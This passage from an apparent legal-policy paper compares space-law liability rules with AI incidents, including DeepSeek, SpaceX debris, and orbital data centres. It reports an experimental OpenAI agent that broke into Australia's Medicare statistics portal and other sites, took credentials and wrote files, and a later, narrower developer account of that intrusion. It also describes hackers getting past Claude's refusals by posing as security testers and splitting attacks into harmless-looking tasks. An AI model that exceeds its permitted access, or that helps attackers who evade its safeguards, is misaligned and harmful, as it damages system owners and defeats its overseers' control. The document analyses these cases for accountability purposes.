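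For both Starlink and DeepSeek's own chatbot, the company can block users much more effectively than the receiving state can. A smuggled terminal is useless once SpaceX refuses to connect it. DeepSeek could have turned away Italian users, as OpenAI did, and its servers would have stopped most of them. In either case, an order from the home state to the company would achieve more than anything the receiving state could do by itself. Even without any penalty, an AI agreement with a version of Resolution 22 would have improved Italy's position in January 2025 by letting it ask China for such an order and complain publicly if China refused.

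Downloaded copies partly solved the Garante's problem. A person who runs R1 on a computer at home sends no data to China. If an Italian hospital installs the model on its own servers, the hospital becomes responsible under the GDPR for the patient data it enters, and regulators can inspect the hospital and collect fines from it. Downloaded copies did not settle whether DeepSeek had lawfully used Italians' data in training, but they moved much of the responsibility for current use to organisations that Italian regulators can reach.

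Copies of a model are a much worse problem for a government that fears what the model can do. If R1 had been able to help people design a pathogen, even a fully cooperative Chinese government could not have removed that ability from Italy. A laptop can run one of the small models distilled from R1 without a network, and it emits no signal that an official could trace. In Iran, Starlink could have been switched off, but SpaceX and two governments would not do it.

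Old copies lose importance over time because they keep the abilities they had when people downloaded them, while new models improve and defenders adapt. The full version of R1 also needs a server that few individuals own, so a country could monitor the companies that rent out such servers. These facts would make a mistake less harmful, but the receiving state still couldn't undo it.

That state would therefore need a say before publication, but the consent rule has no workable equivalent for open-weight models. ITU members can give or refuse consent individually because a satellite operator can serve Kenya and cut off Uganda. Once a developer publishes weights for Kenya, people in Uganda can download them too. Requiring every country's consent would let any one country block open-weight models everywhere, and any weaker rule would allow a model into countries that had refused it.

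## SpaceX debris and an OpenAI agent in Australia

Iran and Italy objected to services that companies ran on purpose, but states wrote the Liability Convention mainly for accidents. American companies have caused both a space accident and an AI accident in Australia. In July 2022 parts of a SpaceX spacecraft fell on farmland in New South Wales. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes health statistics. Neither accident hurt anyone. Australia identified the debris and its home state within weeks, but it learned of the break-in only when OpenAI sent an email almost three months later.

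### The Dragon trunk

SpaceX's Dragon capsule carries astronauts to the International Space Station. Before returning to Earth, the capsule drops its trunk, an attached open cylinder with solar panels on its side. The trunk from a November 2020 mission stayed in orbit for more than a year after the crew came home, then fell uncontrolled.

On the morning of 9 July 2022, people around the Snowy Mountains heard a loud bang. Over the following weeks, sheep farmers found large charred objects on their land. Brad Tucker, an astrophysicist at the Australian National University, matched them to the trunk, whose path had crossed the area that morning. SpaceX confirmed the match in early August.

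Australia's formal notice is dated 26 August. The text, in the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Agreement on the Rescue of Astronauts* (2022), describes three pieces spread over 34.68 kilometres:

- a flat, slightly curved piece about a metre across, weighing about 20 kilograms;
- a triangular piece 3.2 metres long, weighing about 100 kilograms;
- a semicircular piece 2.1 metres long, weighing about 35 kilograms.

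The note gives the spacecraft's international designator, 2020-084A, meaning the first object listed from the 84th launch of 2020. It names the United States as the state of registry and as the "launching authority", the 1968 Rescue Agreement's term for the state responsible for a launch. An official could have written all of this from the debris and public records.

Australian officials had some experience with such events. *Space Debris* (2024), a briefing from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR), lists five in about three years. After the Dragon fall, the Australian Space Agency recovered the debris, dealt with SpaceX and arranged the UN notice. Some debris is harder to trace. In July 2023 part of an Indian rocket washed up in Western Australia, and more than six months later the briefing still listed its launch date as unknown. But officials knew the rocket was Indian,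 so they knew which government to contact.

Australia made no known claim for the Dragon pieces, which had landed in paddocks and done little or no damage. In 2024 SpaceX announced that future Dragons would fire their engines to leave orbit before dropping the trunk, so the trunk would fall into the Pacific.

### Cosmos 954

Canada did make a claim, against the Soviet Union. On 24 January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval surveillance satellite carrying a small nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive fragments across a large area of snow and frozen lakes. Canadian and American teams searched for the fragments until October.

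Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979, a day before the Liability Convention's one-year deadline. It had spent nearly C$14 million on the search and clean-up but claimed only the C$6,041,174.70 that it would not otherwise have spent. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. Lawyers usually describe this as the only claim a state has ever made under the convention.

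The satellite had injured nobody and destroyed no buildings. Canada argued that the radioactive debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use, and it asked for the cost of finding and removing the debris. The settlement did not decide whether Canada was right. The argument matters for AI because the victim of a computer intrusion often suffers little loss beyond the work of finding out what happened.

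### The intrusion into the Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, has a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where anyone can look up total spending on treatments and medicines. The website is separate from the systems that hold patients' records.

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards its public products have. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. It reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.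 The agent then got into parts of the Medicare portal that were closed to the public.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, between 4 and 5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal (still 18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the intrusion after reviewing old test runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox where Services Australia receives security tips from the public |
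| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff see the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw in the portal and alerts the national cyber security centre |
| 19–20 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and his office learn of the intrusion |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it to reporters in New York |

Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 84 days between the intrusion and the email. OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done for the first 54 days, then knew for 30 days without telling Australia. OpenAI later said it had wanted to investigate first so it could give a full account, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*.

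The email also went to the wrong place. Its subject was a "security vulnerability", so it looked like the reports that outside researchers routinely send to such inboxes, and nine days passed before it led anyone to inform the prime minister's office. OpenAI had better contacts than that inbox. An email that DISR (2026) released under freedom of information law offered the department a confidential briefing on the company's plans for an Australian office. Stone adds that OpenAI has roughly 75 staff in Australia, and that its chief executive Sam Altman had met deputy prime minister Richard Marles before the company gave notice. Marles did not know whether Altman knew about the intrusion when they met.

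Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that staff had seen "a technical situation" and so had emailed their technical counterparts. White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, reports that Kwon thought in retrospect they should have gone directly to government officials. His explanation plausibly accounts for the staff's choice of whom to email, but not for why nobody more senior called government officials in the month before.

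### How the accounts differed

Both sides agree that there is no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. On other points OpenAI's account changed within three weeks.

The email of 10 September said that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It also said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials (passwords or keys). When Albanese made the incident public, OpenAI gave a narrower description, which Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) summarized as aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

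Albanese also told reporters that the agent had written files to an internal server (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). Novaknown treated this as an allegation that OpenAI's published account did not support, but OpenAI had admitted it privately two weeks earlier. On 28 September, OpenAI apologized and set out its findings again in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the post, reports that the agent had retrieved internal files, aggregate statistics and credentials, and had written files.

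The most serious correction concerns the credentials, since stolen passwords can give access to other systems. Albanese had reported no sign of a wider compromise of Services Australia's network, but for 18 days the government had been working from a notice that was wrong about the credentials, and it had no way to check the notice against OpenAI's records.

The post also covered three other Australian bodies. OpenAI's agents had obtained technical records from New South Wales's crime statistics bureau and survey statistics from Victoria's health department. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, they failed to get past the access controls, and the material they downloaded seems to have been public. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI considered this last case too minor to meet its own test for disclosure.

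### Logs as evidence

An AI intrusion leaves physical traces, although people who doubt that space law can be applied to AI sometimes argue that software leaves no wreckage. Computers store logs on physical disks, and the agent left files on a government server. Services Australia could confirm for itself that the agent had written them. Once OpenAI had looked up the test run, it could tell Australia which task the agent was working on and what the agent had tried before it got in. An investigator could learn much less from three lumps of titanium and carbon fibre.

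The two cases differ in who has the evidence. A farmer can find a three-metre object without SpaceX's help, and an astrophysicist can match it to a public catalogue of orbits. Services Australia didn't notice the intrusion for 84 days. Even if its staff had noticed, they would have had to follow network addresses, which can mislead. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, OpenAI's agents worked through third-party browsing and download services, according to Gibson, so investigators using the institute's logs would probably have traced the activity to those services first.

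Stone argues that AI companies hold almost all the evidence a victim needs. Its volume is a problem even for them. OpenAI searched the records of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and Altman has spoken of petabytes of logs. Logs also disappear sooner than metal debris, because many organisations delete detailed server logs after a few months. If OpenAI had waited until Christmas to write, Services Australia might have had much less to compare with the company's account.

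Victims and outsiders sometimes find these incidents themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Smalley and Greig report that Hugging Face made the intrusion public five days before OpenAI confirmed it. Engineers at a technology company are better placed to notice an intruder than the staff of a statistics portal. Outside researchers have found other cases, and Stone refers to a set of attempted intrusions collected by Transluce, an independent AI research organisation.

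The Hugging Face case is also the reason Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI found when it reviewed its old test runs after that incident. If Hugging Face had been less alert, the Australian government might still not know. Other victims may not know either. Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, which it has not publicly named.

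The fifth assumption behind the space rules, that others can trace harm to its source, therefore holds for AI only if the developer cooperates or the victim is unusually capable. This is a weaker objection to state responsibility than the literal claim that AI harm leaves no traces, because a law can require a company to keep its logs and hand them over but cannot make up for evidence that never existed.

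### Who had to tell whom

Space law is a poor model for notification because it puts the main duty on the country where the debris lands. Under Article 5 of the Rescue Agreement, a state that discovers a space object on its territory must notify the launching authority and the UN Secretary-General. The Australian Space Agency says Australia may also have to return the debris if the launching authority asks for it. The launching authority must remove hazardous debris on request and pay for the recovery of objects it wants back, but the agreement does not require it to warn anyone before debris falls.

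Canada encountered this gap in 1978. In its claim, it complained that the Soviet Union had given no warning of the re-entry and had been slow to answer questions about the satellite. In 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted non-binding principles under which states should give notice when a satellite with nuclear material on board is likely to come down. Countries do give advance warnings under aviation practice. According to DISR's briefing, Russian airspace authorities told their Australian counterparts about a Soyuz launch two weeks before parts of the rocket fell into the sea off Tasmania in August 2023.

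Falling metal is usually conspicuous enough for this arrangement to work. With an AI agent, the company that ran it may be the only one that knows about an intrusion, so that company has to have the duty to report it. In June 2026, no law clearly imposed that duty for an intrusion like this one. Australia's data breach scheme applies to organisations that lose control of personal information they hold, and the agent took no personal information. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but its category for loss of control of a model covers only cases that cause death or injury. Even if SB 53 had applied, the report would have gone to officials in California.

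Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, thinks AI companies overlook rules that already apply to them. White quotes her describing existing cybersecurity frameworks as "absolutely right front and center relevant" to frontier developers. She may be right about the duty to secure systems, but the government evidently doubted that existing rules were enough on notification. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, issued on 24 September for an urgent review, asked what obligations AI companies should have to notify and cooperate.

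The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them, but kept the findings confidential. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, which is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no new duty and sets no start date.

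Ministers' promises went further than the review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that ministers plan a dedicated AI safety regulator that could penalize companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents or refusing independent checks of their models. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people qualified to do the checks would come from.

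A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have known by the middle of August, but 54 days would already have passed. A duty to report what a company knows does little unless the company must also monitor its agents. OpenAI says it has since replaced live internet access in these research environments with stored copies of web pages, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff to the Medicare intrusion when it happened.

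### Whether a developer is liable for what its agent does

After the Hugging Face intrusion, the news agency AFP described responsibility for an AI that acts on its own as an "untested legal question" in Digital Journal's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). In late September, Hall (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that nobody had yet pursued a case about this kind of hacking in court.

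Criminal law is the hardest route, because hacking offences depend on what a person meant to do. Australia's Criminal Code punishes someone who intentionally causes unauthorized access to restricted data, knowing they have no permission. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, likewise covers a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorization. OpenAI's researchers had asked for spending figures and found out about the intrusion weeks later, so it is hard to see which employee had the necessary intention.

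The Australian code also lets a court convict a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, but an employee, officer or agent must still have carried out the act. Lawyers have understood "agent" to mean someone authorized to act for the company, such as a broker, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the word also covers software.

Albanese had promised "legal consequences" in September and sought advice on whether to involve the police. Several Australian AI experts wanted a prosecution. On 10 November a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Information Age reports that he did not answer directly.

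Civil courts are less likely to accept the excuse that an AI system acted alone. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 goes further, barring anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case on the ground that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law could matter if a victim sued OpenAI in California, where the company has its headquarters.

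Losing that defence does not make a developer liable, though. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the company was careless and that the carelessness caused a loss that courts compensate. The victim might be able to prove carelessness here. Stone cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned months before the Hugging Face intrusion that the company was not monitoring its tests properly, and were ignored. If the report is accurate, OpenAI would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent accessing systems it shouldn't.

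The loss would be harder to establish. The agent broke no equipment, and courts in both countries are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that costs someone only money. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to software from 9 December 2026, would not cover a case like this because they compensate individuals, not governments, and an experimental model inside a laboratory is not a product on the market.

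The Australian review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would no longer have to find an employee who intended the intrusion. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, compared such a model to a gun and said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

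Much would depend on which side bears the burden of proof. Since 2024 Australia has had a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials, and a company avoids conviction only if it proves it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. If lawmakers copied that design, an AI developer would have to open its logs to defend itself. If prosecutors instead had to prove that the developer's precautions were unreasonable, they would have to rely on the developer's own records.

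Strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was careless, would avoid this problem. Rajesh Veeraraghavan, of Georgetown University, told Hall that OpenAI should be held responsible even if its intent was unclear. The best argument against strict liability is that companies might search less thoroughly for intrusions if they had to pay for every one they found. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in its own records. Penalties for concealment help only partly, because a regulator can't easily punish a company for failing to find an intrusion that nobody else knows about.

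The case for strict liability still seems stronger for internal tests. OpenAI chose the model, task and safeguards, and gave an experimental system live internet access. No customer had misused the agent. A company in that position can prevent the harm much more cheaply than the operators of the thousands of websites its agents might visit. A duty to keep and review logs could offset the company's incentive not to look for harm its agents cause.

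### A claim against the United States

Australia took its complaint to OpenAI. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that Albanese told Altman of his "extreme concern", Kwon flew out to apologize, and OpenAI promised an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks. By 29 September, Albanese was calling OpenAI constructive and open, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

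After the Dragon debris fell, the Australian Space Agency also dealt directly with SpaceX, but Australia formally notified the American government too. If the trunk had killed someone, Australia could have claimed compensation from the United States under space law. For the Medicare intrusion, it would have had to construct a claim from general international law.

Australia could not treat the agent's conduct as American under the ordinary rules of attribution. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, by Cory Alpert, a former White House official, notes that nobody suggests Washington ordered the intrusion.

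That leaves due diligence, and a claim on this basis would probably fail for four reasons.

1. The United States would have to have known, or at least to have had good reason to know. Australia's own published view, from 2017, is that a state should take reasonable steps to stop a wrongful cyber act from its territory if it is aware of the act and able to end it. OpenAI itself was unaware of the intrusion until August, when it was long over.

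2. The harm was small. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, requires "serious adverse consequences" for the other state. Albanese himself called the direct implications "minor".

3. States disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace at all. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including an American, agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but listed this among voluntary norms.

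4. The International Law Commission's stricter standard for hazardous activities covers harm that crosses borders through an activity's "physical consequences". A reactor falling from orbit clearly qualifies. Copied files do not, or at least not clearly.

Australia would have a better argument if it complained about American regulation in general. The Hugging Face intrusion and the cases that followed made it public that agents in American laboratories sometimes break into other people's systems, so the United States could not plead ignorance if another agent did serious damage next year. Its voluntary reviews cover models that are about to be released, so they would not normally include an experimental model like the one in the Medicare case, which OpenAI never meant to release. But few other states supervise tests inside AI companies either, and the United States could cite their practice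 as evidence that it had been diligent enough.

A rule copied from Article VI would have helped Australia, though less than it might seem. On Cheng's reading, the United States would be responsible for OpenAI's conduct as if it were its own, but only if that conduct broke an obligation the United States owed Australia. Governments disagree about whether entering another state's computers without causing damage violates that state's sovereignty. On Capurso's reading, Australia would also have to show that the United States had supervised OpenAI poorly, which would be easier if a treaty had required the United States to authorize and continually supervise such tests.

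A rule copied from the Liability Convention would require damage but not a breach. Canada argued that the cost of its search counted as damage, and it had kept accounts precise enough to claim that cost to the cent. Even if the cost of an investigation also counted, Australia would need to know what it had spent. Stone asked how much staff time the incident had taken, whether the agency had needed outside help and what other work had to wait, and nobody could tell him.

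A claim between states would have added little in this case, because the accident was minor and the company cooperated. OpenAI has an office and customers in Australia, and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Hall that the company and the government should be able to work things out because Australia wants OpenAI there. A country where OpenAI has no staff could not count on a visit from the company's chief strategy officer. No country could rely on goodwill if an agent shut down its hospitals and the losses exceeded what the developer could pay.

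State liability might be most useful between rival states. Alpert points out that if the agent had belonged to a Russian or Chinese company, Australia would have assumed that the company's government had attacked on purpose. He fears that in a crisis leaders might have only minutes to decide how to respond. A rule making the home state pay for accidents regardless of intent would leave that suspicion in place, but it would let the state make amends without confessing to an attack, as the Soviet Union did when it paid Canada during the Cold War.

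## The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude

The Medicare intrusion happened during OpenAI's own testing, so the United States was the only state that could plausibly have answered for it. When a foreign customer misuses a model, several states might have to answer for it. In September 2025 Anthropic caught hackers using Claude to break into companies and government agencies in several countries, and concluded that they worked for the Chinese state.

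### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attacks failed, but Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and press reports put the number at four.

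The hackers used Claude Code, a product that lets the model write and run programs by itself. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the use of stolen passwords. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the hackers posed as security testers and split the attacks into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

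The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out that the report did not explain how the company noticed the campaign. In December, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress that an automated system flagged the activity within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and that staff immediately began to investigate (hearing record, House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Over the next ten days the company closed accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. That response therefore ended at most about 24 days after the first confirmed attack.

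### Doubts about the evidence

China rejected the accusation the day after the report came out. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that he was not familiar with the details, that the accusation was groundless and that China opposes hacking (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025). The Chinese embassy in Washington also denied involvement, according to the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*.

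Some security specialists criticized the report too. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender told the BBC that it made "bold, speculative claims" without evidence that others could verify. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders use to check their own systems for the same intruder. Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared these privately with technology firms and research laboratories.

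The basic claim, that hackers used Claude for real intrusions, is probably true. Anthropic had little reason to invent a claim that embarrassed it, and Graham repeated it under oath. The figure of 80 to 90% is harder to interpret because it describes the running of the attacks and leaves out much of the preparation. Klein told CyberScoop that people built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation. A day after publishing its blog post, Anthropic corrected the claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second. The true figure was thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

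Anthropic attributes the campaign to China. As evidence, Graham cited the network the hackers used to hide their location, their choice of targets, and their schedule: they worked Chinese office hours, broke for lunch, and stopped for Chinese holidays. Hackers can fake working hours, and several other countries share China's time zone. The network and the targets are better evidence, but Anthropic has published little about either, and Klein said he could not reveal everything that pointed to China.

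Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could run a private one. She suggested that the hackers wanted Washington to see what they could do. Graham said they used Claude because it was better than anything available in China, an advantage he credited to American limits on chip exports. Anthropic campaigns for those limits, so it has an interest in this explanation. But Saade's theory doesn't fit well with how hard the hackers tried to hide.

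### Four kinds of candidate

Space law assumes that an injured state can identify one home state, or at least a short list of launching States. In the 2025 campaign, the list is longer, and the states on it have very different connections to the harm.

| Candidate | Connection to the campaign | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's home state (United States) | Can regulate Anthropic and order it to close accounts | The hackers were foreigners who broke Anthropic's rules |
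| The state directing the users (allegedly China) | Could have called off the operation | It denies involvement, and a private American company holds much of the evidence |
| The states hosting the servers (the United States for Claude; unknown for the hackers' own network) | Can order hosting companies to keep records or disconnect a customer | They may have had no idea what the machines were doing |
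| The victims' states | Can investigate and require better security | They are the likely claimants, and Anthropic has not named them |

The United States may belong in all the rows except the second. In written testimony, Graham described the targets as foreign governments and global companies, while another witness, the investor Michael Coates, said they were across the United States. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote about the danger of such misuse to the United States when it asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify. If both witnesses were right, the United States could have a complaint against China while other governments had one against the United States.

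Even the user's country can be unknown. In December 2025, someone began using Claude to break into Mexican government networks and continued for about a month. Mexico could identify the tool's home state but not the user's. NDTV's *How Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude To Steal 150 GB Of Mexican Data* reports that Gambit Security, the Israeli company that published the research, did not know who the user was, and that the stolen data included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the same hacker had tried its models and they refused to help.

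### How launching States divide the bill

When several launching States are answerable for the same damage, space law makes them jointly and severally liable. Under Article V of the Liability Convention, a state that pays the victim can claim a contribution from the others. The launching States may agree on their shares in advance, but this does not limit what the victim can demand from any one of them.

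Suppose Brazil's space agency owns a satellite and pays India's to launch it from Indian territory. The satellite falls on a warehouse in Peru and does $10 million of damage. Brazil procured the launch and India carried it out, so both are launching States, and Peru can demand the whole $10 million from India without working out whose engineers made the mistake. If Brazil and India had agreed that Brazil would bear 80% of any damage, India could recover $8 million from Brazil. If Brazil refused to pay, India would bear that loss, without any effect on Peru's compensation.

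Article IV covers states that never cooperated. Suppose an American satellite collides with a Japanese one, each launched from home by its own government, and the wreckage does the same $10 million of damage in Peru. Both governments would be liable to Peru for the full amount, but they would divide it between themselves according to fault. If the United States was three-quarters to blame, it would bear $7.5 million and Japan $2.5 million. If their shares of fault can't be established, each would bear $5 million.

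The collision rule fits the Claude case better than the joint-launch rule does, because Anthropic and the hackers had no common plan. But when space objects collide, each state has usually registered its own object. An AI equivalent would need proof that a particular state was behind the user before that state could be made to share the cost of compensation.

### Whether the home state should pay for a foreign user

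Victims of the 2025 campaign would have gained little from either rule. Stolen secrets do not clearly count as damage under the Liability Convention, and international law has no general ban on spying. A more destructive attack would test the rules better. The Star reports that in August 2025 Anthropic said Chinese hackers had used its AI against telecommunications companies and government databases in Vietnam. Suppose a similar attack, directed by the Chinese state, later wrecked $10 million of equipment at a Vietnamese power station.

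Under the ordinary law of attribution, China would be responsible for hackers it had directed or controlled, and the United States would owe only due diligence. According to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, this duty arguably extends to AI agents that a state allows companies to develop or deploy on its territory, including when others misuse them. It adds that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm. In September 2025, the United States could have replied that it had no warning and that the company stopped the campaign soon after finding it. That defence is weaker now because the committee wrote in its letter of 26 November 2025 that state-sponsored hackers could run such campaigns with American models "even when providers maintain strong safeguards". The Mexican intrusions began the following month.

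If an AI treaty copied the rule of joint and several liability, Vietnam could claim the $10 million from the United States without arguing about diligence, and the United States could then try to recover it from China. This has some appeal because Anthropic supplied skill that saved the attackers labor. Graham estimated that Claude let one operator do the work of a ten-person team. Anthropic could also see every request and close the accounts, while Vietnam could see only what happened on its own network. The American government can order Anthropic to produce its records, so it would have a better chance than Vietnam of proving a case against China. A country in Mexico's position, with no known user to pursue, may be able to claim only from the developer's home state.

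The owner of a satellite that photographs farmland normally operates it, while an AI developer serves millions of strangers who decide what to do with the model. Starlink is a closer comparison because it also serves millions of strangers. Lawyers usually understand the Liability Convention to cover collisions and falling debris, and nobody expects the United States to pay for a robbery that a customer planned over a satellite connection. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty doesn't clearly cover what customers do either. Selling access to Claude is an American activity, but what a foreign customer does with Claude isn't necessarily one. *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that the treaty doesn't even explain how a home state's responsibility relates to a launching state's liability.

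Claude, however, searched for weaknesses and wrote the programs to exploit them, whereas a satellite link would only have transmitted commands the hackers had chosen. That puts the developer somewhere between a telephone company and a contractor who has been lied to about the job.

Anthropic could see the requests but could not necessarily recognise them as part of an attack. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a request to find vulnerabilities should raise an immediate flag. But honest security staff routinely make the same request, and blocking it would stop them from repairing their systems. The hackers also spread the work over many accounts, so the pattern appeared only when someone looked at the accounts together. A home state that had to pay for every attack might insist on much closer surveillance of ordinary users, including those in other countries.

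Joint liability would also let a hostile state shift its costs to another country. China could attack Vietnam with an American model, deny it, and leave the United States to pay. India can refuse to launch a Brazilian satellite until Brazil signs an agreement on costs, but the United States has no chance to demand such an agreement from a foreign intelligence service that opens accounts under false names.

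For these reasons, full liability for whatever a foreign user does seems too broad. It would be fairer to make the home state liable only for damage that reasonable monitoring would have prevented. If $4 million of the damage in Vietnam came after such monitoring would have caught the hackers, Vietnam could claim that $4 million from either the United States or China, and the other $6 million only from China. An independent body would need Anthropic's logs to work out when the hackers should have been caught, and it would have to judge what monitoring was reasonable in a field where methods change every few months. The rule would still leave Mexico without compensation for damage that no reasonable monitoring could have stopped.

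### The same campaign with an open-weight model

The hackers could instead have downloaded an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. If they had first removed its training to refuse, they would not have needed to lie to it about being security testers. In September 2025, that model would have been weaker than Claude. Based on the UK AI Security Institute's estimates of how far open-weight models lag in hacking skills, they would have caught up with the September 2025 Claude by about the middle of 2026.

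The victims might have found the intruders in their networks, but no developer could have warned the other targets. Much of the evidence against China would also have been missing, because the hackers' working hours, their holidays and the full list of targets came from what Anthropic could see on its own service. Investigators might not have been able to tell which model the hackers used, and a victim who doesn't know the model cannot name the developer's home state. If the hackers had rented servers, the hosting company might have known who paid for them, but it would not normally record what its customers asked a model to do.

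Graham used this possibility to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. He told Congress that if Chinese groups had models as good as American ones, "We simply won't see the attacks coming." He was talking about models that China controlled, but his concern applies equally to a published American model once somebody has downloaded it.

Open weights also create a problem for the fault-based rule. If a home state is liable only when its developer could have noticed the misuse, a developer that publishes its weights frees its government from liability, because it can no longer notice misuse. Governments would only have to pay for the misuse of closed models, whose developers can catch hackers and warn their victims. To avoid this, the rule would have to cover careless publication, making the home state liable if it should not have allowed the release given what tests had shown the model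 could do.

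## AI data centres in orbit

During the 2025 campaign, Claude ran on servers on the ground, where no treaty provision like Article VI applies. Several companies now plan to run AI models on satellites. Those satellites would need a rocket, a link to the ground and an entry on a national register, so all of space law would apply to them.

### What has flown and what companies propose

An orbital data centre is a satellite, or a group of satellites linked by lasers, that carries AI chips and powers them with solar panels. The attraction of orbit is more solar energy. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth.

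SpaceX has by far the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the FCC for permission to operate up to a million satellites. The next month it bought xAI, which develops the Grok models, and so became a frontier AI developer as well as a launch company and satellite operator. Cavalier (2026) connects the purchase with the satellite plan in *Is the SpaceX Acquisition of xAI the Kickstart of the Orbital Data*.

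The FCC approved the constellation, now called Starmind, on 25 November. The deadlines are one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). The approval was partial and does not show that any Starmind satellite is operating (EconoTimes, 2026, *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute*). On 1 December Nvidia announced a computing platform that it is designing with SpaceX for the satellites (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

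Far less hardware has flown than is planned. The table combines the plans listed in *To ODC or not to ODC* (Christensen and Shi, 2026) with the flights described in that paper and by Forethought.

| Company | Country | In orbit by May 2026 | Planned satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | United States | None | 1,000,000 |
| Starcloud | United States | 1 demonstration satellite | 88,000 |
| Blue Origin | United States | None | 51,600 |
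| Cowboy Space | United States | None | 20,000 |
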